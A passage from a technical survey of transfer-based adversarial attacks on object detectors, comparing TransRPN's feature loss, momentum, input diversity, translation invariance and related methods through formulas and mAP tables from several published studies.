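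Like other log losses, this one weights each proposal by 1 − s_j, so proposals whose scores the attack has already lowered get the most weight. The 2018 version counted only proposals scoring above 0.4. The 2021 formula has no such cutoff, so proposals that no longer matter can dominate the gradient.

The shape loss pushes the predicted offsets t_j away from the right ones, t*_j:

$$L_s = \exp\left(-\sum_j z_j \, \|t_j - t^*_j\|^2\right)$$

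Minimising L_s makes the offset errors larger. The 2018 attack instead pulled every offset towards a fixed value of 100,000. A box can't move 100,000 anchor widths, so this value only serves to push each box right and down and make it larger. It also gives the shape loss a slope of about 200,000 for each offset, whereas the slope of the confidence loss never exceeds 1. Although the 2018 attack added the two losses, the shape loss probably determined nearly all of the combined gradient's direction.

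The exponential in the 2021 version has the opposite effect. If 50 proposals each have a squared offset error of 0.1, the sum is 5 and the exponential multiplies the gradient by about 0.007. This doesn't matter when the shape loss is used alone, because the momentum update normalises the gradient. But when the shape loss is added to another loss, it may contribute almost nothing.

The feature loss, which gives TransRPN its results, ignores scores and boxes. It compares k feature maps of the clean image, f_i, with the same maps of the attacked image, f′_i:

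$$L_f = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{f_i \cdot f'_i}{\|f_i\| \, \|f'_i\|}$$

Each fraction is the cosine similarity of the two maps, treated as vectors, and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. For example, changing the features (3, 4) to (4, 3) lowers the similarity to 0.96, but doubling them to (6, 8) leaves it at 1. The loss therefore rewards changes in the pattern of the features, not in their overall strength. The attacker needs no labels, annotated bounding boxes or list of proposals.

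Li and colleagues used three feature maps, which for VGG16 come from the layers conv3-3, conv4-3 and conv5-3. Conv5-3 is the backbone's last convolutional layer, so the gradient of the feature loss never passes through the RPN's own sliding window or output layers. Despite its name, TransRPN attacks a backbone trained as part of a detector.

#### A zero gradient at the start

The published algorithm starts from the clean image, where every cosine similarity equals 1. This is the highest possible value, so the gradient is zero, and dividing it by its L1 norm would divide zero by zero.

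In practice, rounding errors may leave a tiny gradient that normalisation and the sign function turn into a full step in an arbitrary direction. An implementation could also add a little noise first. With a decay factor of 0.5, the weight of an arbitrary first step in the running sum would shrink quickly, but with a factor of 1 it would count as much as every later step. PGD avoids the problem because it usually starts from a random point. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) uses PGD with a similar cosine loss to attack image classifiers through a publicly available backbone.

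### Settings and stopping rule

TransRPN uses the original MI-FGSM update, but subtracts the step because it minimises the loss. The settings are μ = 0.5, α = 1, at most 20 iterations and ε = 15. At μ = 0.5, all the earlier gradients together have less weight than the current one, because 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on never reaches 1. The momentum is much weaker than with the μ = 1 that Dong and colleagues used.

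The stopping rule also differs. Dong's group set the step size to ε/T, so T steps could never exceed the budget. In TransRPN, 20 steps of size 1 could exceed the budget of 15, so the algorithm checks the largest pixel change after each step. If that change exceeds 15, the attack stops and returns the previous image.

A single pixel value can therefore end the attack. If it moves in the same direction at every step, it reaches the limit of 15 after 15 steps, and the next step ends the attack even if most other values could still change. I-FGSM and PGD would hold that value at its limit and keep changing the others.

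Li and colleagues tested step sizes from 0.2 to 2 with no limit on iterations and found that mAP hardly changed. Using up the budget takes at least 75 steps at the smallest size but can take as few as 7 at the largest. With step size 1, the attack grew stronger up to about 20 iterations and then levelled off. They attribute the levelling off to reaching the budget.

They computed perturbations on four RPNs and tested each set on nine detectors, using 1,000 random images from the COCO validation set. All mAP values use an IoU threshold of 0.5.

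### Transfer from four RPNs

The table shows each detector's mAP on clean images, on images with random noise of the same budget, and on images attacked through each RPN:

| Detector and backbone | Clean | Noise | VGG16 RPN | ResNet50 RPN | ResNet101 RPN | ResNet152 RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VGG16 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet50 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
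| Faster R-CNN, ResNet101 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet152 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| SSD, VGG16 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| SSD, ResNet50 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| SSD, MobileNet | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| YOLOv2, MobileNet | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

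Perturbations from all four RPNs nearly disabled every Faster R-CNN, but only those from the VGG16 RPN did comparable damage to the YOLO detectors. With perturbations from the three ResNet RPNs, YOLOv3 still scored 0.17 to 0.19.

Perturbations transferred better between detectors of the same family than between detectors that only shared a backbone design. Those from the ResNet50 RPN cut the mAP of the VGG16 Faster R-CNN by 87%, but cut the mAP of the SSD with a ResNet50 backbone by only 26%. This could mean that training a backbone with an RPN produces similar features in different networks. The Faster R-CNN models may also have had other things in common, such as input size or training code.

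Li's team suggest that ResNet's skip connections, which carry features past some of the layers, make its gradients less general than VGG16's. The choice of layers could also matter, since the ResNet attacks used the feature maps after the first three residual blocks. VGG16 did not always produce the stronger attack in the 2018 experiments. Perturbations from the VGG16 RPN reduced the mAP of R-FCN, a region-based detector, from 60.1% to 54.5%, while those from ResNet101 reduced it to 52.0%.

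Li and colleagues also attacked two models that outline each object instead of only drawing a box. Perturbations from the VGG16 RPN lowered the accuracy of Mask R-CNN, which has an RPN, from 0.54 to 0.02, and that of YOLACT, which has none, from 0.49 to 0.07. Accuracy also fell to zero on a Mask R-CNN from Detectron2. The paper calls Detectron2 a "real-world API", but it is an open-source software library, so the test does not cover a closed commercial service.

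### Features against final outputs

The most informative experiment keeps the VGG16 RPN and changes the loss. These are the resulting mAP values for six of the nine detectors:

| Loss | Faster R-CNN, VGG16 (white-box) | Faster R-CNN, ResNet50 | Faster R-CNN, ResNet152 | SSD, VGG16 | SSD, ResNet50 | YOLOv3, MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
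| Confidence | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Shape | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Confidence + shape | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Confidence + feature | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Shape + feature | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Feature | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Every loss reduced white-box mAP to 0.02 or less, so the losses differed mainly in how well they transferred. Averaged over the eight detectors other than the surrogate, the confidence loss removed 23% of the clean mAP, the shape loss 40% and the feature loss 86%.

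The contrast is even sharper for the ResNet50 RPN. The confidence loss lowered the score of that RPN's own detector from 0.58 to 0.05, but on all five SSD and YOLO detectors these images did the same damage as random noise, to two decimal places.

#### The overfitting explanation

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting. The confidence and shape losses target the RPN's final predictions, so the attack can produce a pattern that works only on that RPN. The feature loss changes the earlier feature maps, which are more similar across detectors.

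The results fit this explanation, but they also undermine the original idea that the RPN itself is the shared weakness. If it were, attacking one RPN's scores should at least transfer to other RPNs. But the confidence loss left the ResNet50 Faster R-CNN at 0.36, and its RPN does the same job as the VGG16 one. The attack overfits to one set of trained weights or one backbone, not just to the RPN's design.

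The attack that did transfer computes its gradient from the backbone alone. Two further tests would show how much the detector training matters. One would apply the same feature loss to a VGG16 trained only to classify ImageNet photographs. The other would attack the three layers in TransRPN one at a time, since they range from the middle of the backbone to its end.

Chow and colleagues add some independent evidence that the loss matters more than a shared backbone. They used Faster R-CNN's full training loss to attack a model with a VGG16 backbone, then tested the images on SSD300, which also uses VGG16. SSD300's mAP fell only from 76.11% to 75.80%. Their perturbation budget of about 8 was smaller than TransRPN's 15, which may explain part of the difference.

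#### Why adding losses made the attack weaker

Adding the confidence loss to the feature loss raised the mAP of YOLOv3 from 0.05 to 0.15. Li and colleagues say that the extra term diverts part of the gradient and that MI-FGSM's normalisation can't prevent this.

The shape loss did less harm in combination. Adding it to the feature loss raised YOLOv3's mAP to only 0.07, and adding it to the confidence loss changed almost nothing. One would expect this if the exponential shrinks the gradient of the shape loss, but the experiments don't measure the gradients directly.

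The shape loss on its own transferred better than the confidence loss on every detector. Chen, He and colleagues found the opposite order when they suppressed relevance maps on YOLOv3. Targeting the class outputs lowered a Faster R-CNN's score to 20.5%, while targeting box size left it at 32.5%. The two attacks use different surrogates and losses, so there may be no general rule about which output to target for the best transfer.

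#### Random resizing and padding

Li and colleagues also tried input diversity, which randomly resizes and pads the image at each step and often improves transfer between classifiers. In their results, it weakened the attack in 34 of the 36 pairings of four RPNs with nine detectors and made no difference in the other two, though they describe its effect as negligible. With the VGG16 RPN, for example, mAP rose from 0.02 to 0.11 on the ResNet50 Faster R-CNN and from 0.05 to 0.11 on YOLOv3.

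The paper suggests that classification techniques don't carry over because detection is more complicated, but the feature loss may offer a simpler explanation. An image keeps its class label when it is resized, but its features move to different positions on the feature map. If the attack compares the features of a resized image with those of the original, their similarity is already low without any perturbation. The paper doesn't say whether the clean image went through the same transformation.

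### Comparison with rival attacks

#### UEA

Wei, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection*, had already combined attacks on class scores and features. Their method, UEA, trains a generator network that turns a photograph into an attacked version in a single pass. This takes about 0.01 seconds per image, compared with 9.3 seconds for DAG. The generator's training loss includes DAG's class loss and a feature loss on two VGG16 layers:

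$$L_{Fea} = \sum_m \|A_m \circ (X_m - R_m)\|_2$$

X_m is the feature map at layer m, and R_m is a random map fixed during training. A_m gives more weight to positions covered by high-scoring proposals, and the circle means position-by-position multiplication. The loss pulls the features of objects towards the random map, whereas TransRPN only pushes features away from their clean values.

For the comparison, Li and colleagues used UEA's test setting, with VGG16 detectors and VOC images of 300 × 300 pixels:

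| Attack | Faster R-CNN | SSD300 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| DAG | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| UEA | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| TransRPN | 0.04 | 0.26 |

UEA did more damage to SSD300 than TransRPN did, but it also changes images much more. Chow and colleagues measured a maximum pixel change of 0.343 for UEA on a 0–1 scale, or about 87 on the 0–255 scale, which is nearly six times TransRPN's limit. They say this high distortion is probably why UEA transfers so well.

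Distortion may not be the only reason. Wei and colleagues also trained a generator with the class loss alone, and it worked well on Faster R-CNN but had little effect on SSD300 until they added the feature loss. Li's team found the same pattern three years later with a different method of computing the perturbation. Neither experiment fully separates the two explanations, because UEA has no fixed pixel budget and adding a loss term could have made its perturbations larger.

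UEA's published results may also be optimistic. In Chow's tests, it lowered SSD300's score from 76.11% only to 47.08%, and Faster R-CNN's from 67.37% to 18.07%. Chow's group attribute the weaker Faster R-CNN result to resizing, since UEA generates 300 × 300 images and that detector took 600 × 600 images, but resizing does not explain the SSD300 result.

#### Dispersion reduction

The second competing method does not need a detector. In *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019) attack a single feature map of an ImageNet classifier by minimising its standard deviation. This makes the values in the map more alike, much like lowering the contrast of a photograph so that objects are harder to see. Of the VGG16 layers they tried, the middle ones worked best.

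Li and colleagues ran dispersion reduction on COCO images of 224 × 224 pixels. At this size, the mAP of the ResNet50 Faster R-CNN fell from 0.28 to 0.17 under dispersion reduction and to 0.02 under TransRPN. YOLOv3's mAP fell from 0.18 to 0.06 and 0.03, respectively. Dispersion reduction took 1,000 iterations and TransRPN at most 20.

The two attacks in this comparison differ in their surrogate as well as their loss. TransRPN used a backbone trained for detection, while dispersion reduction used one trained for classification. TransRPN's large lead when attacking Faster R-CNN could therefore come from using a surrogate of the same family as the target.

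The size of TransRPN's lead over dispersion reduction is also uncertain. Lu and colleagues reported that 100 steps of dispersion reduction on a VGG16 classifier, with ε = 16, lowered the mAP of a ResNet50 Faster R-CNN on COCO to 2.5%. Li's run of the same method left an mAP of 17% despite using ten times as many steps. The detectors and image samples were different, but if the 2.5% result is representative, the two attacks are about equally strong against this kind of detector.

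### Resized and compressed images

An attacked image may be resized or compressed before it reaches a detector. Li and colleagues shrank their images to between 75% and 100% of the original size and padded the edges with zeros. They report only a slight rise in mAP for each RPN.

The 2018 attack on RPN outputs was far more sensitive to resizing. When Chow and colleagues computed it at 600 × 600, it reduced Faster R-CNN's score to 4.78%, but the score rose to 53.21% when the images were enlarged to 700 × 700 and to 58.45% when they were shrunk to 300 × 300. TransRPN's feature loss may produce patterns that survive resizing better, but its sign steps may also explain the difference, since they tend to create larger perturbations than the 2018 attack does.

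JPEG compression gave a similar result for TransRPN. Li's team lowered the image quality setting from 100 to 20 and again described the rise in mAP as slight. For the VGG16 RPN, mAP stayed below 0.25 on every detector at the lowest quality. A rise to near that level would still be a considerable recovery for a detector that started at 0.02. They don't report mAP on clean images at the same quality, so it is unclear how much of the remaining damage comes from the compression itself.

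### The missing test of momentum

The experiments with TransRPN vary the loss, RPN, step size and number of iterations, but not μ, which is never set to zero. One variant mixes the momentum attack with the plain iterative one, always with random resizing. Adding this mixture changed mAP by no more than 0.02 on any detector. The paper doesn't explain how the two updates were mixed, so this is weak evidence that momentum makes little difference.

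The paper on dispersion reduction contains a better comparison, although with a different loss. Lu and colleagues computed attacks on ImageNet classifiers with and without momentum and tested the images on detectors. These are the COCO results with a VGG16 classifier, ε = 16 and 100 steps of size 4:

| Attack | YOLOv3 | SSD | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, classification loss | 21.6% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
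| MI-FGSM, classification loss | 19.0% | 7.0% | 4.4% |
| Dispersion reduction | 19.8% | 3.9% | 2.5% |

Momentum helped on all three detectors, but changing the loss helped more on SSD and Faster R-CNN. Averaged over all three classifiers, five detectors and two datasets, mAP after these 100-step attacks was 20.7% with PGD, 18.5% with MI-FGSM and 12.8% with dispersion reduction. Adding momentum to PGD therefore lowered mAP by 2.2 points, compared with 7.9 points for changing the loss.

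The paper's summary averages of 26.1% for PGD and 22.8% for MI-FGSM make dispersion reduction look better than it should, because they include weaker 20-step runs, while the average for dispersion reduction includes only 100-step runs.

The comparison may not completely isolate the effect of the loss. Lu's team ran dispersion reduction with Adam, an optimiser that also keeps a running average of past gradients, in their tests on Google's commercial image services. Their published algorithm has no such average, but if they used Adam on the detectors too, some of the 7.9 points could come from a form of momentum.

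Momentum mattered more in the shorter runs. With 20 steps of size 1, MI-FGSM reduced average mAP to 27.1%, compared with 31.5% for PGD. A pixel that often changes direction can't get far in 20 small steps, but it has many chances to reach the limit in 100 steps of size 4. TransRPN also uses steps of size 1 and at most 20 iterations, so momentum could have helped it by a few points. It gained much more on YOLOv3, 29 points, from using its feature loss instead of its confidence loss.

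*Enhancing the Transferability via Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack* (2022) instead applies momentum to a guidance map that determines how the attack should disturb each feature. Using four surrogates, this attack fooled a hardened Inception-ResNet v2 classifier 93.2% of the time, compared with 82.5% for FIA, an earlier feature attack, and 75.0% for the ordinary momentum attack. These tests cover only classifiers, but they suggest that momentum can help choose which features to attack as well as smooth the steps.

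A direct test of momentum in TransRPN would compare μ = 0, 0.5 and 1 with the same feature loss and small random start. It would also have to replace the current stopping rule, which could give the attacks different numbers of steps because pixels change direction more often without momentum and take longer to reach the limit. Clipping each pixel to the budget and running every attack for exactly 20 steps would avoid this. The most useful victims would be SSD and YOLO attacked through the ResNet RPNs, where TransRPN leaves mAP values between 0.15 and 0.31, because most of the Faster R-CNN scores are already too close to zero to show an improvement.

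## Momentum variants in transfer tests between detectors

Attackers often combine MI-FGSM with input diversity (DI), which randomly resizes the image, or with translation invariance (TI), which blurs the gradient. Both techniques come from work on classifiers, and four studies have since tried one or both in transfer attacks on detectors. TI did more damage than DI in the two studies that compared them. None of the four studies reports results for two runs that differ only in momentum.

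### Input diversity

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, borrowed the idea from data augmentation, where random changes to training images help to prevent a network from overfitting. At each step, the attack transforms the current image with probability p. It enlarges a 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 329 × 329, then pads it with zeros to 330 × 330. The gradient comes from the transformed copy T(x_t; p):

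$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(T(x_t; p), y)}{\|\nabla_x J(T(x_t; p), y)\|_1}$$

Backpropagation through the resizing returns a gradient for the original pixels, so the attacked image keeps its size. With p = 0, the method is ordinary MI-FGSM.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues ran the attack with and without each technique on four ordinary ImageNet classifiers, using ε = 15, μ = 1 and p = 0.5. Averaged over the 12 pairs of different models, the success rates were:

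| | Without momentum | With momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Without DI | 15.6% | 41.4% |
| With DI | 36.9% | 65.3% |

Momentum added 26 points without DI and 28 points with it, so neither technique made the other redundant. Against three hardened classifiers, the average attack success rate rose from 3.3% with neither technique to 18.5% with both. The detector studies below have no comparable table.

### Translation invariance

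Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, designed TI to attack hardened classifiers. They had noticed that these models rely on different regions of an image than ordinary classifiers do. A perturbation fitted closely to the surrogate's regions may therefore miss the victim's. Their remedy was to look for a perturbation that still works when the image shifts by a few pixels:

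$$\max_{x^{adv}} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, J(T_{ij}(x^{adv}), y) \quad \text{with} \quad \|x^{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here T_ij shifts the image by i pixels along one axis and j along the other, by at most k pixels each way, and w_ij is the weight of that shift. With k = 10, each step would need 441 gradients. To avoid this cost, the authors assume that a small shift hardly changes the gradient. The attack can then compute one gradient, at the unshifted image, and convolve it with a kernel W made up of the weights:

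$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{W * \nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|W * \nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}$$

Convolution replaces each entry of the gradient with a weighted average of that entry and its neighbours. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have gradients of 4, −1 and 4, and the kernel gives weights of ¼, ½ and ¼. The middle value becomes 1 − 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so the attack raises that pixel instead of lowering it. Momentum averages gradients for the same pixel over several steps, while TI averages over neighbouring pixels within one step.

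The name "translation-invariant" (TI) is slightly misleading, because the method is easier to understand as a smoothing filter than as a consequence of translation invariance. If shifting an image left the loss exactly unchanged, every term in the sum would have the same gradient as the unshifted image, and averaging would do nothing. The blur comes only from the method's assumption that the gradient map stays in place while the image moves.

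### Applying DI and TI to a detector

An attack that combines DI with a box loss must transform the labelled boxes along with the image, because the objects move when the image shifts or shrinks. A classifier's label stays correct under the same changes, so attacks on classifiers can skip this step. The kernel version of TI doesn't require it either, because it never shifts the image.

Detectors also resize their inputs, which could cancel DI's random resizing. DI's padding prevents this by making the object smaller relative to the whole frame, a proportion that stays the same when the detector resizes the frame. DI can still fail for other reasons, and it weakened TransRPN's feature attack.

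### From Faster R-CNN to YOLOX and CentripetalNet

In *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2022) describe GARSDC, an attack that sends altered images to the victim detector and uses a genetic algorithm to improve them based on the boxes and scores it returns. GARSDC works better from a good starting point, so the team first used momentum and TI to look for perturbations that transfer well.

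The attacks used a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet50 backbone as the source model. The loss was the cross-entropy summed over all predicted boxes, with the detector's own classes as labels, and the perturbation budget was 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 13 out of 255. The target detectors were YOLOX, a one-stage detector, and CentripetalNet, which builds boxes from pairs of corner points. Of the attacks tested, M-TIFGSM, which combines momentum with TI, lowered mAP the most.

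Transfer was strongest after about 20 iterations and then declined, which the paper attributes to overfitting. Step size also matters, because an attack with small steps may not have used its full perturbation budget by then.

The paper plots the mAP values instead of listing them. Its discussion doesn't compare M-TIFGSM with the same attack without momentum, so the lead could come from TI alone. The result supports using the combination but gives little evidence of what momentum contributed.

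A later experiment in the paper tests how much the transferred perturbations help as a starting point. On GFL, a one-stage detector with a backbone from the ResNet family, an earlier query attack lowered mAP to 21% with them and 31% without. On YOLOX, which has its own backbone design, the result was 31% either way. GARSDC also left YOLOX at 31% when it started from the Faster R-CNN perturbation alone, but adding a second perturbation, computed on an SSD with a VGG16 backbone, lowered this to 23%. Adding a surrogate with a different backbone therefore strengthened the attack, much as extra surrogates do against classifiers.

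### DI and TI with a box loss

The earlier query attack is PRFA, which Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack*, compared with three transfer attacks. PRFA needs no gradients. It changes random rectangles of the image and keeps a change if the detector's output gets worse. For the comparison, the team computed every perturbation on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet50 backbone, then tested it on three one-stage detectors:

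| Attack | Faster R-CNN (surrogate) | ATSS | YOLOv3 | FCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 54% | 45% | 54% |
| Dispersion reduction | 5% | 51% | 43% | 51% |
| DI | 1% | 48% | 43% | 48% |
| TI | 2% | 39% | 40% | 42% |
| PRFA | 21% | 30% | 22% | 27% |

TI transferred better than DI to all three victims, although DI did slightly more damage to the surrogate. Both were weak on YOLOv3, where TI removed only 5 of 45 points and DI removed fewer. PRFA did the least damage to Faster R-CNN and by far the most to the other detectors. It used more than 3,000 queries per image on average, all to the surrogate and none to the three victims.

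The paper doesn't mention momentum for the DI and TI runs. It calls them DIFGSM and TIFGSM, and the corresponding names in the original papers refer to versions without momentum. The runs therefore probably didn't use momentum, although a software library's default settings could have added it. The paper also doesn't give the number of iterations.

Targeting only the bounding-box loss may have limited both attacks, whereas Liang, Li and colleagues targeted the classes. Dispersion reduction targeted neither, and its poor transfer is harder to explain, since Lu and colleagues had used it to reduce a Faster R-CNN to 2.5% with images made on an ImageNet classifier. The ResNet50 features could be one reason, because TransRPN also transferred less well to one-stage detectors from ResNet than from VGG16.

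All these figures come from the first 100 images of the COCO validation set, which contain roughly 700 objects in 80 classes. TI lowered FCOS's mAP by 12 points, from 54% to 42%, which would be hard to attribute to chance, but gaps of two or three points could easily change with another sample.

### Momentum attacks computed on a classifier

In *Relevance Attack on Detectors*, Chen, He and colleagues used momentum only in two baselines, MI-DI-PGD and MI-TI-PGD, which combine it with DI and TI respectively. Both did much less damage than the relevance attack, which suppresses the maps of pixels that matter to a detector's output. However, the team computed the two momentum attacks on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and the relevance attack on the detector YOLOv3.

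The compared attacks therefore differ in surrogate, loss and use of momentum. The classifier attacks also had a narrower target, the single label that Inception v3 gave to the whole picture, even though a COCO photograph usually shows several objects.

All the attacks had a budget of ε = 16 and took ten steps of size 2. The last column below averages the mAP of the eight detectors other than YOLOv3:

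| Attack | Surrogate | Faster R-CNN | Eight detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.7% | 42.4% |
| Gaussian noise | – | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| PGD | Inception v3 | 35.4% | 38.6% |
| MI-DI-PGD | Inception v3 | 30.0% | 33.6% |
| MI-TI-PGD | Inception v3 | 25.4% | 30.3% |
| Box-size attack | YOLOv3 | 26.6% | 30.6% |
| DAG, with larger steps | YOLOv3 | 23.4% | 27.5% |
| Relevance attack | YOLOv3 | 17.0% | 21.1% |

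PGD transferred from the classifier did less damage than random noise, and MI-DI-PGD did only slightly more than the noise. The noise was strong, though, with a standard deviation of 9, so about one value in 13 changed by more than the attacks' limit of 16. The relevance attack's perturbations had a root-mean-square size of only about 6.5, so size alone can't explain their effect.

MI-TI-PGD matched the box-size attack computed on YOLOv3, even though it never used a detector's gradients. Momentum and TI together lowered the average by 8.3 points compared with PGD, but the experiment did not test either one alone. Of the two momentum attacks, the one with TI beat the one with DI on every detector, although DI averaged four gradients per step and TI needed only one.

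#### The same techniques inside the relevance attack

Chen, He and colleagues also added DI, TI and scale invariance (SI) to the relevance attack itself. SI makes four copies of the image, divides the pixel values of each by a different power of two, and averages the gradients. It lowered the average over the eight detectors from 25.0% to 21.1%, and the final version of the attack includes it. TI raised the average slightly, to 25.7%.

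SI had the opposite effect on the classifier, where adding it to PGD raised the average from 38.6% to 40.2%. Evidently, a technique that improves transfer from one surrogate and loss can weaken it from another. Momentum's benefit on classifiers may not carry over unchanged to every detector loss, and this paper doesn't test momentum with the relevance loss.

### A targeted attack with averaged gradients

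Ding, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack for Object Detection*, set a harder goal. Their attack, RCEN-MI-FGSM, tries to make a detector label every object "person" while leaving the boxes in place. Each step of the attack works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. With probability 0.5, add the gradient from a copy with altered brightness and contrast. With the same probability, add one from a copy with altered hue and saturation.
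3. Average these gradients, and set the result to zero in a random area inside the object's box.
4. Add the normalised result to the running sum, and remove everything outside the box.
5. Subtract a step in the direction of the sum's sign.

Changing colours doesn't move objects, so the labelled boxes stay correct. Pixels in the erased area have a zero gradient and would stay unchanged for that step without momentum, but the running sum keeps changing their values in the earlier direction.

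#### The loss

The authors replace the cross-entropy for the classes with a difference between raw scores:

$$L = \max_{i \neq t} Z_i - Z_t$$

Z_t is the score for the target class, "person", and Z_i is the score for any other class. Lowering L raises the target's score above the highest score among the other classes. With cross-entropy, the gradient shrinks as the target's probability approaches 1, and Ding and colleagues argue that this makes the later gradients too alike.

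MI-FGSM already rescales each gradient, so the gradient's shrinking length should matter little for a single object. With several objects, cross-entropy gives less weight to those the detector already classifies as "person", while the new loss keeps optimizing them. DAG's similar loss drops proposals that are already misclassified, which may partly explain its weak transfer.

#### Results

The baselines were MI-FGSM, a TI attack (TIM) and an SI attack (SIM). All runs used 15 steps of size 0.01, μ = 1 and a budget of 0.05, so five steps in the same direction were enough to take a pixel to its limit. The table gives the victim's mAP:

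| Surrogate and victim | Clean | MI-FGSM | TIM | SIM | RCEN-MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN to RetinaNet | 55.6% | 41.1% | 15.4% | 18.2% | 12.7% |
| YOLOv3 to RetinaNet | 55.6% | 35.3% | 18.4% | 20.4% | 14.4% |
| YOLOv8 to RetinaNet | 55.6% | 39.2% | 17.4% | 15.2% | 10.8% |
| RetinaNet to YOLOv8 | 56.3% | 35.8% | 17.4% | 15.2% | 9.8% |
| YOLOv8 to RetinaNet, on VOC | 49.5% | 30.3% | 27.6% | 28.3% | 24.8% |

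The paper doesn't state explicitly whether TIM and SIM include momentum, but the shared setting of μ = 1 suggests they do. If they do, adding TI to momentum lowered RetinaNet's mAP by a further 25.7 points in the first row. If they don't, TI alone lowered it far more than momentum alone did. MI-FGSM was the weakest attack in either case.

The size of TI's advantage is less certain. On VOC, it shrinks to 2.7 points. The TIM and SIM values for transfer from YOLOv8 to RetinaNet also match those for the reverse transfer to three decimals. This could be a coincidence, but a copying error seems more likely.

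White-box results for Faster R-CNN differed much less. MI-FGSM lowered the score from 61.0% on clean images to 15.5%, TIM to 13.2%, SIM to 9.2% and the new attack to 8.8%. These scores are high compared with the near-zero scores in untargeted attacks, perhaps because the goal was narrower. The clean scores are also high, because the team selected 2,000 COCO images that the models already recognised correctly.

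The reported success rate is the share of clean mAP that an attack removes. Transferred from Faster R-CNN to RetinaNet, RCEN-MI-FGSM reduces mAP from 0.556 to 0.127, a success rate of 77%. A dog that the detector misses counts the same as a dog it labels a person, so the rate shows that the attack damages detection, but not how often it produces the chosen label.

The team kept momentum in the attack throughout a test of its components on YOLOv8. With averaged gradients, the attack reduced white-box mAP to 16.8%. Adding the new loss lowered this to 10.7%, and confining the perturbation to the boxes lowered it to 5.7%. The last improvement is surprising because every perturbation allowed inside the boxes is also allowed without that restriction. MI-FGSM alone had reduced mAP to 12.5% on the same detector, so averaging the gradients may have weakened the white-box attack.

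### The transfer results side by side

The table brings together the main runs, with all budgets on the 0–255 scale:

| Study | Surrogate | Victim | Attack and loss | Momentum | ε | Steps | mAP before | mAP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang, Li and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | YOLOX | TI, class loss | Yes | 12.75 | 20 | 52% | Plotted only |
| Liang, Wu and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | ATSS | DI, box loss | Not mentioned | 12.75 | Not stated | 54% | 48% |
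| Liang, Wu and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | ATSS | TI, box loss | Not mentioned | 12.75 | Not stated | 54% | 39% |
| Ding and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet | MI-FGSM, targeted | Yes | 12.75 | 15 | 55.6% | 41.1% |
| Ding and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet | TI, targeted | Unclear | 12.75 | 15 | 55.6% | 15.4% |
| Ding and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet | RCEN, score difference | Yes | 12.75 | 15 | 55.6% | 12.7% |
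| Chen, He and colleagues | Inception v3 | Faster R-CNN | PGD, image label | No | 16 | 10 | 40.7% | 35.4% |
| Chen, He and colleagues | Inception v3 | Faster R-CNN | DI, image label | Yes | 16 | 10 | 40.7% | 30.0% |
| Chen, He and colleagues | Inception v3 | Faster R-CNN | TI, image label | Yes | 16 | 10 | 40.7% | 25.4% |
| Chen, He and colleagues | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | SI, relevance | No | 16 | 10 | 40.7% | 17.0% |

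The two ATSS rows give the cleanest comparison of DI with TI. The DI and TI rows from Inception v3 allow the same comparison with momentum included, and TI does better in both pairs. The PGD row can serve as a baseline for the Inception v3 DI and TI rows, but only to measure the combined effect of momentum and the added technique. The relevance row shares only its victim, budget and number of steps with the three rows above it.

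The first two RetinaNet rows are comparable if TIM used momentum. The third also changes the loss, the augmentation and the attacked area. Comparisons between studies are much weaker because one study used 100 images, another used 2,000 preselected images and a third used the full validation set of 5,000. For example, MI-FGSM's 41.1% on RetinaNet and TI's 39% on ATSS come from different victim detectors, images and attack goals, so they can't be used to rank momentum against TI.

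## Two-stage, one-stage and transformer detectors compared

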